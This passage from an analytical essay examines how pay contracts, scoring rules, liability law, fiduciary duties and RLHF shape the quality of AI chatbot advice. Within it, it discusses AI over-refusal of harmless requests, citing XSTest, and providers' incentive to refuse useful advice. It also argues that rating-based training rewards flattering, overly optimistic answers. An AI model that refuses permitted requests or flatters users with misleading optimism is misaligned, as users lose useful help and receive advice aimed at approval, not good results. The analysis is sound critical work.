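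The funds also tracked their benchmarks less closely than similar funds tracked the indexes they most resembled. The variance of the gap between a fund's return and the index's return was 37% higher. Among stock funds that calculated the fee over three years, those that had done worst in the first two years increased this variance by 58% in the third, compared with 24% for those that had done best. Funds without performance fees showed the same pattern, but only about a third as strongly. This fits the theory that managers gamble when they have little left to lose, though the difference between 58% and 24% is only weakly significant.

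Some managers chose a benchmark that was easier to beat. Of the 80 funds that managed their own investments, 20 measured themselves against the average mutual fund, which usually trails the market. None of the 28 funds with outside managers did so. Another 18 funds dropped the fee during the decade, all after it had turned negative. Nine of those merged with other funds or closed, and the other nine kept their managers and raised their average charges by 0.16 percentage points. A manager's promise to share losses gives a client little protection if the manager can cancel it after a bad year.

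It is also unclear how much of the better performance the fees caused. Elton and colleagues acknowledge that skilled managers may choose such fees to advertise their skill. The advertising seems to have worked, because funds with performance fees attracted more new money than other funds, even after allowing for their past results.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

A client can also pay an adviser for accurate forecasts, so the adviser earns money by being right even when the news is bad. A scoring rule sets the payment by comparing the forecast with what happens. The rule is proper if honesty maximises the adviser's expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast lowers it. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that always paying $5 is proper but gives the adviser no reason to be accurate; the same is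 true of a flat advice fee.

One strictly proper rule is the quadratic score:

score = 2 × probability given to what happened − sum of the squares of all the probabilities

Suppose an adviser believes that a fund has a 70% chance of doing better than a savings account over the next year.

| Forecast for the fund | Score if the fund does better | Score if it does not | Average score, given the adviser's belief |
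|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |

At $100 a point, the honest forecast earns the adviser $58 on average, and exaggeration or excessive caution costs the adviser $8. In general, an adviser who believes q and reports p loses 2(p − q)² points on average, so doubling the size of a lie quadruples the loss.

This works well for a fund because its price is public, so the client can check the forecast a year later even without having invested. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) builds on the same idea by proposing to score experts on things that anyone can observe whichever option the client picks. Most decisions are harder to check, because nobody learns how the rejected job or the postponed operation would have turned out.

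### When the forecast decides what happens

To illustrate the problem, Chen and colleagues describe a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The forecast chance of profit is currently two-thirds for solar and 40% for wind. An expert knows that the true chance for solar is only one-third and agrees with the forecast for wind. The company pays experts for improving the forecast for the option it chooses, and ignores the forecast for the other option because nobody will see that option's result.

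If the expert is honest about solar, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because they had nothing to add on wind. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company invests in solar, and the expert earns an average of two-ninths of a point for having corrected the solar forecast. The expert loses no points for the false claim about wind, because the company never tests it. The company ends up with a one-third chance of profit instead of 40%.

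An expert can also do damage without making a false forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives an example in which the best action has several equally likely outcomes and a bad action has a certain one. If the best action has two possible outcomes, an honest forecast earns an average of 0.5 under the quadratic score for that action and 1 for the bad one. An expert who wants a high score therefore recommends the bad action and correctly predicts its outcome.

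Chen and colleagues proved that a client who wants strictly honest forecasts for every action must take each action with some probability. Suppose the client takes the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time. The client then multiplies the score for the second option by 20, so that its forecast counts as much on average as if the client always took that option. With this method, one client in twenty deliberately takes the option with the worse forecast. A company might accept that for small advertising decisions, but a patient choosing between two operations would not.

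Competition is another solution. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that if a client has at least two forecasters, and one's gain is the other's loss, then always taking the action with the best forecast leads the client to the best action in every equilibrium. The forecasters would have to be real rivals, however. Two chatbots from the same provider would share the winnings, whichever scored better.

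### What Oesterheld and Conitzer prove

Oesterheld and Conitzer study a client who asks one expert for a recommendation and a forecast of what will happen if the client follows it. The client follows the recommendation, sees the result, and pays the expert according to the forecast and the result. The payment rule is proper if the expert can do no better than to recommend the action they believe is best for the client and forecast its outcome honestly.

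They prove that a proper rule can reward the expert for only one fact about the recommended action: its expected utility, or how good its result will be for the client on average. Suppose the client cares only about average dollars. One fund will certainly gain $1,000, and another has an even chance of gaining $3,000 or losing $1,000. No proper rule can strictly reward the expert for revealing which kind of fund the recommended one is, because such a rule would also reward experts for picking actions with predictable outcomes. The expert may still report the risk honestly, but earns nothing extra for doing so.

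They also prove that, apart from some extreme cases, the payment has to be a straight-line function of the client's actual result. If the client has no private information, it takes the form

payment = f(m) × y − g(m),

where m is the average result that the expert forecasts and y is the result the client gets. The multiplier f(m) is the expert's share of the result. It can't be negative, and it can't fall as the forecast rises. The price of the share, g(m), then follows from f except for a constant. A 20% share of gains and none of losses breaks this rule, because the payment bends at zero.

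The client in effect sells the expert shares of the result, at a price that rises with each purchase. Suppose the price of a 1% share starts near zero and reaches $10 once the expert holds 10%. An expert who expects the client to gain $1,000 values each 1% share at $10, so the expert buys 10% and stops. The client can then work out the expert's forecast from the amount the expert bought.

| Forecast the expert reports | Share of the result | Price of the share | Expert's average profit if the true expectation is $1,000 |
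|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 5% | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| $1,000 | 10% | $50 | $50 |
| $2,000 | 20% | $200 | $0 |

Recommending a worse action also earns the expert less, because the expert owns part of the result. With an action worth only $500 on average, the expert could earn at most $12.50, by buying 5% of the result. The contract therefore works without the client knowing what the other actions would have produced. The expert compares them before recommending one, and the client only has to measure what happens afterwards.

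Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the result to several experts and conclude that none of them should be able to bet against the client's decision. That rules out the position of a bookmaker or a trading platform that takes the other side of its customers' trades.

The proof depends on assumptions that many real advisers would not meet. One is that the expert has no other interest in the decision, so an adviser who earns a $300 commission on one fund might still recommend it when another is better. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who have such an interest. Chen and colleagues describe its solution as compensating the expert for the loss when the client chooses something the expert likes less. For a commission seller, that would mean paying $300 for honest advice against the sponsored fund. Oesterheld and Conitzer also measure the result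 by its value to the client, which does not always match the dollar amount. A provider paid a share of the dollars would recommend a gamble worth $1,100 on average over a certain $1,000, even to someone who could not afford to lose.

### The path not taken

A fair price for advice would depend on how much better off the client is than they would have been without it. If a client would have bought the recommended fund anyway and gains $800, an adviser with a 10% share earns $80 even though the advice changed nothing. Comparing the result with a savings account or an index doesn't distort the adviser's recommendation, as long as the adviser can't affect the comparison. But the client can't use that comparison to judge whether the advice was worth its price.

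Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, shows how little a record of decisions can reveal. In the model, a decision-maker picks an option, a rival adviser recommends one, and an outside observer sees only the result of the decision-maker's pick. The observer wants to know which is better informed, and each wants to be the observer's choice. If they choose at the same time, the observer can eventually find out by adding up scores. But when there are two options, no such scoring test can both identify the better informed side and secure more than half of the achievable benefit, the share a coin toss would secure, because the decision-maker starts choosing in order to look good.

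Chatbot users have no reason to compete with their chatbot in this way. However, Babichenko also considers people who do what they think is best, and finds that no one can then tell from the record whether following the adviser would have led to better results. A provider that wanted to charge for ignored advice could therefore never prove what the advice was worth.

With enough users, a provider could measure the average effect of its advice by experiment, for example by giving half of a large group its most careful answers and the other half its ordinary ones. Suppose results typically vary by $1,500 from user to user and the careful answers improve them by $50 on average. The experiment would need about 14,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. ChatGPT has more than enough users for this. The average could justify a price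 for everyone, but it could not show how much any one user owes.

### Other obstacles for a chatbot

Many results arrive too late to matter much to the provider. Suppose better pension advice gains someone $1,000 in 25 years' time, and the provider discounts future income at 8% a year. The $1,000 is then worth $146 to the provider today, and a 10% share of it is worth less than $15. The $5 check described at the beginning was worth making at any stake above 2.5%, but if its $200 benefit took 25 years to arrive, the stake would have to be above 17%. Mutual funds avoid this problem by settling their performance fees over periods of three months to five years. A chatbot provider could do the same, but would then have a reason to favour whatever looks good within five years.

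The provider would also need access to the user's accounts to see the result for as long as the contract lasts, and many people would refuse to give an AI company that access. The provider could not rely on users to report their results, because a user who owes 10% of an $800 gain saves $80 by denying it. If the provider shared losses too, users would have a reason to invent them.

Much of the advice people want from chatbots isn't about money. Oesterheld and Conitzer's shares pay the expert $1 for each unit of value to the client, so someone has to measure the value of a year without back pain or a good choice of school. A cruder measure distorts the advice. A chatbot that earned $10 for each kilogram a user lost would earn more from a harsh diet that took off twelve kilograms than from a healthy one that took off eight.

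Paying an adviser a share of users' results works less well when users ignore the advice, because the pay then depends on the users' own decisions. Most of the German investors who accepted free advice ignored it. But a share also gives the adviser a reason to offer advice that people can stick to. Suppose an ideal savings plan is worth $1,000 to those who follow it, and one user in five does. A simpler plan is worth $600, and three in five follow it. The average user gains $200 from the ideal plan and $360 from the simpler one. An adviser with a share would therefore offer the simpler plan, while one scored by experts on the plan's quality would offer the ideal one.

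Finally, a provider that earns a share of results has a reason to choose its clients. The table shows two clients of a provider that takes 10% of any gain and bears 10% of any loss, both measured against a savings account.

| | Client who is doing well | Client in difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Result without advice | $1,000 | −$500 |
| Result with advice | $1,050 | −$100 |
| Value of the advice to the client | $50 | $400 |
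| Provider's share | $105 | −$10 |

The provider would compete for the first client and turn away the second, who would gain eight times as much from the advice. Bookmakers restrict winning customers for a similar reason. The contract could correct this by subtracting from each client's result an estimate of what that client would have earned alone. The provider would then get $5 from the first client and $40 from the second. But the $40 depends on an estimate that the second client would have lost $500 alone, and the provider earns an extra dollar for every $10 it can add to that estimated loss.

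## Liability for harmful AI advice and the duty of loyalty

Courts could make providers bear part of their users' losses by ordering them to pay compensation for bad advice. Unlike a contract that gives a provider a share of its users' results, this doesn't require the provider's agreement. The law could also impose a duty of loyalty, which would forbid providers to put their own interests ahead of their users'. Lawyers and many investment advisers already owe their clients this duty.

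### What a claim costs the provider

The outcome stake that damages create is

outcome stake = chance that the user claims and wins × share of the loss that the court awards

Suppose a user loses $5,000 by following careless advice. If one in 50 such users claims, and half of those win the full amount, the provider has a 1% chance of paying $5,000. Its expected payment is $50, so its outcome stake is 0.01. That is two and a half times the stake from the risk of losing a subscriber in the earlier example, and fifty times the stake for a free user.

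In that example, more careful advice cut the chance of the loss by five percentage points, which was worth only $1 to the provider. Liability for damages would add $2.50 to that benefit, so the provider would gain from taking the extra care if it cost less than $3.50.

The chance of a successful claim is low partly because lawsuits are expensive. A lawyer who takes a third of the award would earn $1,667 from this case, which pays for only a few hours' work. Almost nobody sues over $50. Damages therefore give providers more reason to prevent large losses than small ones, whereas reputation does the opposite.

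Providers can also limit what they owe through their terms of use. OpenAI's American terms have capped its liability at $100 or the user's payments over the past year, whichever is greater. They have also required most disputes to go to individual arbitration, which prevents users from joining a class action. Courts don't always enforce such terms, particularly when someone has been injured.

A class action combines many claims. Suppose 100,000 users follow the same wrong answer and lose $5,000 each, or $500 million in total. Suppose also that their lawyers have a 30% chance of recovering a fifth of the losses. The provider then expects to pay $30 million, or $300 per user. Lawyers who take a quarter of the award can expect $7.5 million, which could pay for years of work.

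| Type of claim | Provider's expected payment per user | Outcome stake |
|---|---|---|
| Individual claim, 1% chance of full compensation | $50 | 0.01 |
| Individual claim, 1% chance, award capped at $100 | $1 | 0.0002 |
| Class action, 30% chance of recovering a fifth | $300 | 0.06 |

Of these, only the class action would justify the $5 check described at the beginning, which required a stake above 0.025. But a class action requires a problem that the users have in common, such as a chatbot giving everyone the same wrong tax deadline. If a chatbot gave 100,000 people different bad advice about their pensions, a class action would be a poor fit because a court might have to examine each conversation.

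### How bonuses can cancel the effect

Liability may also change how product makers pay an adviser. In the earlier formula for an adviser on commission, a larger penalty w for unsuitable advice moves the threshold for recommending the sponsored product back towards 50%. *When Liability is Not Enough* (Honda, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2022) shows that a larger penalty can fail to do this when product makers pay bonuses.

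In their model, two equally good firms sell rival products, A and B, through one adviser, who sees two clients in turn. Each firm pays a commission on every sale and a bonus, b, if both clients buy its product. The commissions are equal and cancel out, so the first client gets unbiased advice. But if the first client buys A, the adviser needs only one more sale of A to earn the bonus. The adviser then recommends A to the second client if

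q > ½ − b ÷ (2w),

where q is the probability that A suits that client.

If all values of q are equally likely, each firm chooses a bonus of two-thirds of w. The table assumes that a firm earns $1,000 on each sale before it pays the adviser.

| Penalty for unsuitable advice | Commission | Bonus | Threshold for the second client |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $741 | $200 | 17% |
| $600, if firms kept their payments the same | $741 | $200 | 33% |
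| $600, after firms adjust their payments | $482 | $400 | 17% |

When the penalty doubles, the firms double the bonus and cut the commission, and the advice is as biased as before. The adviser still tells a third of second clients to buy the product that is less likely to suit them. If the firms had left the bonus and commission unchanged, doubling the penalty would have halved the bias. The penalty improves the advice only above about $1,160, when the commission has fallen to zero. At $2,000, the firms stop paying the adviser altogether.

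The same thing happens in the model if the adviser's reluctance comes from conscience rather than law. Honda and colleagues conclude that regulators should directly control the form of payments, because advice in their model is unbiased once bonuses are illegal. They acknowledge that very high liability would also work, but it might drive advisers out of business.

This problem affects a chatbot provider only if sellers reward it for sales volume. A provider that accepts no money from sellers has nobody to compensate it for taking the risk. Advertisers who pay per view or click, as in ChatGPT, don't create this distortion either, although their payments may bias advice in other ways.

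### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's bad advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

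The ruling applies most naturally to companies whose chatbots answer questions about the companies' own products. Air Canada knew its own policy and could have checked the answer, but a company that makes a general-purpose chatbot has no such knowledge of most subjects its users ask about. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts.

American lawsuits have mostly concerned deaths and psychological harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued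 OpenAI in California in August 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility, and the case was still pending in early 2026.

These cases are of little help to someone who has lost $5,000. American product liability law usually leaves purely financial losses to other kinds of claim, such as negligence or misrepresentation. To win one of those, a user generally has to show that it was reasonable to rely on the answer, which the provider's warnings can make difficult. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company's warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact.

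By early 2026 no court was known to have held the maker of a general-purpose chatbot liable for bad financial, legal or medical advice. In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping someone try to reopen a settled case. The insurer was suing over its own legal costs, so a victory would not establish that users can recover theirs.

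So far, users have borne the cost of relying on bad legal answers from AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. OpenAI was not a party to the case and paid nothing.

### New statutes and their limits

Some American legislators want to make claims easier. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. This rules out the argument Air Canada made, but users still have to prove the rest of their case. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would let people sue in federal court over defective AI systems and limit companies' power to avoid liability through their terms.

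A bill introduced in New York, S7263, would make chatbot providers liable for harm from answers that amount to practising professions such as medicine or law without a licence. Providers could not avoid liability by telling users they were talking to a machine. The bill would deal with the obstacle that warnings created in *Walters*, but would also give providers a strong reason to avoid these subjects.

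The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further in some respects. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts may presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove. Companies cannot exclude this liability in their terms.

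But the directive does not cover purely financial loss, which according to its preamble should not by itself lead to liability. It compensates people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. A saver who loses money in a fund that a chatbot recommended therefore has no claim under the directive, even if the chatbot was defective, and would have to rely on national law.

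Even some claims for physical injury may fail. The preamble also states that information is not a product. In the 2021 *Krone* case, decided under the previous directive, a newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on sore skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper containing wrong advice is not a defective product. Courts might treat a chatbot differently, because its software produces the advice instead of just carrying it, but no ruling has settled this.

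The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on a provider's fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### The boundary of regulated advice in Britain

In Britain, a client who loses money through a financial adviser's unsuitable advice can complain free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and a compensation scheme covers many claims against firms that have failed. If one in ten such clients complained and half of them won full compensation, the adviser's outcome stake would be 0.05. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot that gave the same advice would have a stake of zero through this route.

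The difference depends on the regulatory perimeter, the boundary around activities that require FCA permission. Unlike general information, regulated advice involves a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. The FCA considers that general-purpose chatbots fall outside its remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it.

*AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA's board, drew on 140 written submissions to examine the boundary of regulated advice. It found that the existing rules work well when AI only helps someone do a task. They work less well once AI compares options and recommends one, because a recommendation from a general-purpose chatbot can resemble regulated advice without the same protection.

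Mills also warned that providers could develop referral arrangements and paid placement outside the regulatory perimeter before regulators catch up. Both pay providers for steering customers, like the commissions that Britain has banned for investment advisers. Regulated firms also complained that the rules restrict how personal their support can be, while a chatbot can use everything a customer tells it.

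The review's first recommendation was that the FCA consider studying the use of general-purpose models outside the regulatory perimeter, within three to six months. The FCA could then change its guidance, leave things as they are, or recommend a new perimeter to the government, since the Treasury decides where it lies. Mills suggested that in the longer term the FCA should seek stronger powers, including over specific activities by companies it does not fully regulate.

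The industry largely welcomed this. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, called for "a level playing field for regulated firms". These firms compete with chatbots for customers, so stricter rules on chatbots would benefit them.

The sharpest criticism of the FCA's position came from Gareth Fatchett of FS Legal Solicitors, who asked several widely available models for specific financial advice to test whether their users receive anything the law regulates (*Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, 2026). The question is whether regulation should depend on the tool's purpose or on the content of its answer. For example, a user might give a chatbot their age, income and debts and ask which of two funds to buy, and the chatbot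 might name one and explain why it suits them. A human adviser who gave the same answer for a living would normally need the FCA's permission.

Fatchett concedes there are "genuine legal complications". One may be the requirement that a firm carry on the activity as a business. OpenAI sells access to a system that can discuss almost anything, and it is debatable whether that makes it a business that advises on investments. Mills asked for legal experts to study this test. The FCA's distinction gives companies certainty, but it protects a provider that never advertises its chatbot as a financial adviser, even when millions of people use it as one.

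Many of these people overestimate their protection. In an April 2026 survey of 5,026 people, only 40% knew that someone who took advice on investment options from a general-purpose AI tool would have no formal route to recourse, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). In July the FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. Of these, 44% wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated, and International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that 32% expected compensation if AI advice went wrong.

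The FCA gave its main response on 19 October in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. Rusu (2026), its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the regulator was incorporating six of the review's seven recommendations into existing work. The FCA asked providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, but set no deadline. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026), Rusu said the answer was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clear.

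Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). The review had suggested studying the perimeter for six months, which run until January 2027, so the FCA seems to have ruled out one possible answer early.

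Its reluctance has a practical basis. In the speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive, Rathi (2026), argued that legislation will never keep up with the technology. Rathi's example was "buy now, pay later" credit, which took about six years to come within the regulatory perimeter. Rathi said that the FCA had intervened without waiting. On chatbots, however, the FCA has so far only made a request, which providers may ignore.

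Disclaimers could correct the mistaken belief that compensation is available, but they probably won't stop many people from following bad advice, since warnings had little effect in most of the experiments described earlier. They also don't increase the provider's outcome stake, and might reduce it. If an English court reasoned like the one in *Walters*, a prominent disclaimer would make it harder for a user to show that relying on the answer was reasonable.

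### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

A fiduciary duty forbids advisers from profiting at a client's expense without consent, so it would go further than damages by restricting payments for steering clients. In 2026, two papers proposed such a duty for the companies behind AI assistants.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, bases the duty of loyalty on how AI assistants behave. A company that designs a chatbot to seem attentive, personal and competent invites people to treat it as an adviser, so the company should accept an adviser's responsibilities. The company would have to act in the user's best interests, protect private information, and deal with conflicts of interest by disclosing them, removing them or declining to answer. It would have to disclose a conflict if a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised. For example, a company that receives funding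 from payday lenders would have to say so when a user asks about small business loans.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, distinguishes relationships that are fiduciary by definition, such as that between a trustee and a beneficiary, from those that become fiduciary because one party undertakes to act in another's interest and the other reasonably relies on it. Lange argues that developers create the second kind of relationship through design. They build assistants that present themselves as working for the user, they keep control of how those assistants behave, and they encourage people to share personal information that makes leaving harder.

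The strength of the undertaking depends on the assistant's purpose, how much it invites users to disclose, and how long they are meant to use it. A developer would probably not owe a duty to someone who asks a search tool a single question, but would owe loyalty, care, good faith and candour to someone who uses a general-purpose assistant for months, with saved instructions and personal details. The argument does not necessarily extend to models that people download and run themselves.

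Erickson accepts disclosure of a conflict of interest as a minimum, while Lange draws on a stricter rule under which the fiduciary must eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop acting. A chatbot provider that earns money from investment adverts could comply by dropping them, separating them fully from the answers, or no longer answering questions about investments. The stricter rule looks more promising because disclosure has worked poorly in experiments. Lange also sees a possible conflict when a developer shapes its assistant using measures of engagement or user satisfaction, even if no advertiser is involved.

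An adviser can breach the duty of loyalty without causing the client a loss. Courts can order a disloyal adviser to hand over the profit, which helps when nobody can tell whether the advice made the client worse off. But this remedy discourages disloyalty only if someone discovers the breach. Suppose a provider secretly favours an advertiser for $3 a click and has a 1% chance of having to repay it. The expected repayment is three cents, so the provider still earns $2.97 a click on average. Ten million clicks would bring in $30 million, which might lead a regulator or a class action lawyer to investigate, but they would need access to the provider's records to prove the breach.

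### Objections to the duty

One objection is that a chatbot is a tool, and people don't expect loyalty from tools. Erickson replies that the duty would belong to the company, not the software. Unlike a simple tool, a chatbot can also ask about a user's debts and recommend a loan. This reply works for assistants that give personal advice, but is weaker when the same model translates a menu. Lange avoids part of the difficulty by tying the duty to long and personal use, though companies would then need to know when a user's use has become long and personal enough.

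Another objection is that the company already owes loyalty to others. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised this in 2019 against an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries for their users' data. Directors have duties to the company and its shareholders, and a business funded by advertising profits from its customers' attention. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty would distract from stronger measures, such as promoting competition. Law firms and fund managers have owners too, so a business can serve clients loyally and still make a profit. But an advertising business would have to give up some income to serve its users loyally, which makes precise rules and active enforcement more important.

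Companies may also argue that users agreed to terms denying any fiduciary duty. Lange notes that courts often hold fiduciaries to an undertaking even when the contract denies it. Some legal scholars, however, regard fiduciary duties as terms that the parties would have agreed to if they had negotiated, which suggests that clear terms could exclude them. This disagreement affects how much protection companies would get from disclaimers like those the FCA requested. On Lange's view, a disclaimer would not release a company whose product behaves like a personal adviser.

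A user's best interests can also conflict with the user's wishes. Erickson discusses someone who asks for tips on vaping. A loyal assistant could mention the risks and still answer, as a sensible adviser would, but refuse to help with seriously harmful or illegal acts. Erickson admits that it is hard to draw the line between the two kinds of request. The same problem arises in financial advice when a client prefers a savings account because market losses would keep them awake. An assistant that insists on investments with a higher expected return is not clearly acting in that client's interest.

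### What the duty did for annuity buyers

Research on human brokers suggests that a duty of loyalty can improve advice. Variable annuities are retirement products that combine investment funds with insurance, and American insurers have typically paid brokers more for selling the expensive ones. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang found that sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'.

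In 2016 the US Department of Labor adopted a rule that would have made brokers fiduciaries when they advised on retirement accounts and let many clients bring class actions. Egan, Ge and Tang found that after the Department proposed the rule, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52% and insurers made relatively more low-expense products available. They estimate that investors were better off overall. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, so much of the change came from firms preparing for a duty that never fully took effect.

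The insurers' response is encouraging because they also changed their products, whereas in the model by Honda and colleagues, product makers restore the bias by changing how they pay advisers. The difference may be due to the proposed rule, which dealt with conflicts of interest and not just compensation for losses. But the rule affected the whole country at once, so other market changes could account for part of the fall in sales.

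*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, by Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi, avoids this problem by comparing annuity sales in neighbouring counties on either side of American state borders. The courts of only one of the two states hold all brokers to a fiduciary duty. The duty raised investors' risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points a year, or about $250 a year on $100,000.

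A fiduciary duty can raise returns either by increasing firms' costs and driving some out of business, or by stopping brokers from giving bad advice. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi concluded that higher costs alone could not explain their results, so the duty seems to have limited bad advice directly. This weakens the objection that the duty only adds paperwork.

The evidence is strongest for advisers with a conflict that outsiders can see. An annuity's commission and charges are on record, so a court can ask why the broker chose a more expensive one. The same approach could work for a chatbot that earns commission on what its users buy. The duty of care matters more than the duty of loyalty when a provider has no such conflict but skimps on checking its answers, and the annuity studies provide much less evidence about the duty of care.

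### When refusing is the cheapest answer

A provider can avoid most liability by refusing to give advice. Refusing is tempting because a provider that pays for its users' losses gets no share of their gains.

Suppose a chatbot's answer to a question about savings makes 95 users in 100 better off by $500 each and the other five worse off by $5,000 each. The average user gains $225. If each person who loses has a 1% chance of winning full damages, the provider expects to pay $2.50 for every user it answers. It earns perhaps a cent or two from the answer itself, so its incentive to answer depends on how many users it would lose by refusing. The table uses the earlier assumptions that a subscriber is worth $200 to the provider and a free user $10, and that one in ten people who lose money leave. It also assumes that a refusal makes one user in 50 leave.

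| Expected cost to the provider, per user | Subscriber | Free user |
|---|---|---|
| Answering: damages | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Answering: users who leave after a loss | $1.00 | $0.05 |
| Answering: total | $3.50 | $2.55 |
| Refusing: users who leave | $4.00 | $0.20 |

The provider answers subscribers and refuses free users, although the answer is worth $225 on average to users in either group. Many of the people it refuses would be those least able to afford a human adviser. Mills thought personal recommendations from AI might help such people.

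Companies already try to limit their responsibility for professional advice. In October 2025 OpenAI reworded its usage policies, which forbid people to use its services for tailored legal or medical advice without involving a suitable professional. After reports that ChatGPT would stop discussing these subjects, OpenAI said that the chatbot's behaviour had not changed. The policy makes users responsible while ChatGPT keeps answering. This is better for most users than a refusal, but it leaves those who get bad answers without compensation.

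Training can make a model too cautious. In *XSTest* (2023), Paul Röttger and colleagues asked several models 250 harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. That model is long obsolete, and its refusals came from safety training rather than fear of lawsuits. They still show how easily a company that worries more about harmful answers than about unanswered questions can make its model refuse useful requests.

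How often liability leads providers to refuse to advise depends on the legal standard. The calculation above assumes that the provider pays for any loss that follows from its advice. If it pays only when it was careless, and the five losses in 100 were bad luck despite reasonable care, it owes nothing and has little reason to refuse. But users then have to prove the company was careless without seeing its records. A law like the New York bill, which would base liability on the kind of advice rather than the care taken, is more likely to lead to refusals.

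A duty of loyalty carries less risk, because a provider can comply and keep answering if it gives up the payment that causes the conflict. Erickson also stresses that a fiduciary may make honest mistakes. Some providers might still find it more profitable to keep the advertisers and drop the advice, which Lange's rule would allow.

The law could instead treat a needless refusal as a failure of care. A saver with $10,000 who is told only to consult a professional may leave the money in a poor account for years. But to win damages, the saver would have to prove what the chatbot would have recommended, that they would have followed that advice, and how much they would have gained. A regulator could more easily ask a chatbot a standard set of questions and count how often it refuses those a competent adviser would answer.

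## Training on approval and training on later results

Contracts, damages and legal duties apply to the provider, but the model gives the advice. If training rewards answers that people like immediately, the model's advice may not be aimed at good results for users, even when the provider has a large stake in those results.

### How ratings train a chatbot

The provider first trains a model to predict text, using an enormous amount of writing, and then to imitate good answers. The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's ratings and has three steps in its standard form.

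1. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. The provider trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the provider adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model usually assumes that

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)),

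where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance is 73%. The third step also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Ratings are seldom the only reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several questions the company considers, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. A computer can check arithmetic immediately, but nobody can tell when a conversation ends whether a saver will be better off next year.

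People therefore rate advice by the result they expect, and the advice can change that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes RLHF reward unrealistic optimism. Suppose the person with $10,000 in savings earns 4% on it and also owes $1,500 on a credit card that charges 24%. Paying off the card from savings would leave them $300 a year better off.

| Advice | Gain the user expects after reading it | Average gain after a year |
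|---|---|---|
| Move the savings into a fund that "should do very well" | $800 | $100 |
| Pay off the credit card first | $300 | $300 |

Advice to invest in the fund gets the higher rating at the end of the conversation, but advice to pay off the card would score higher if the rating were based on the average result. The immediate rating is the same whether the fund later gains or loses $800, so the model's reward has an outcome stake of zero.

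Such ratings contain some information about the quality of advice, since investors in the fund experiment were slightly less satisfied after bad advice. But a more reassuring tone could easily outweigh such a small difference.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

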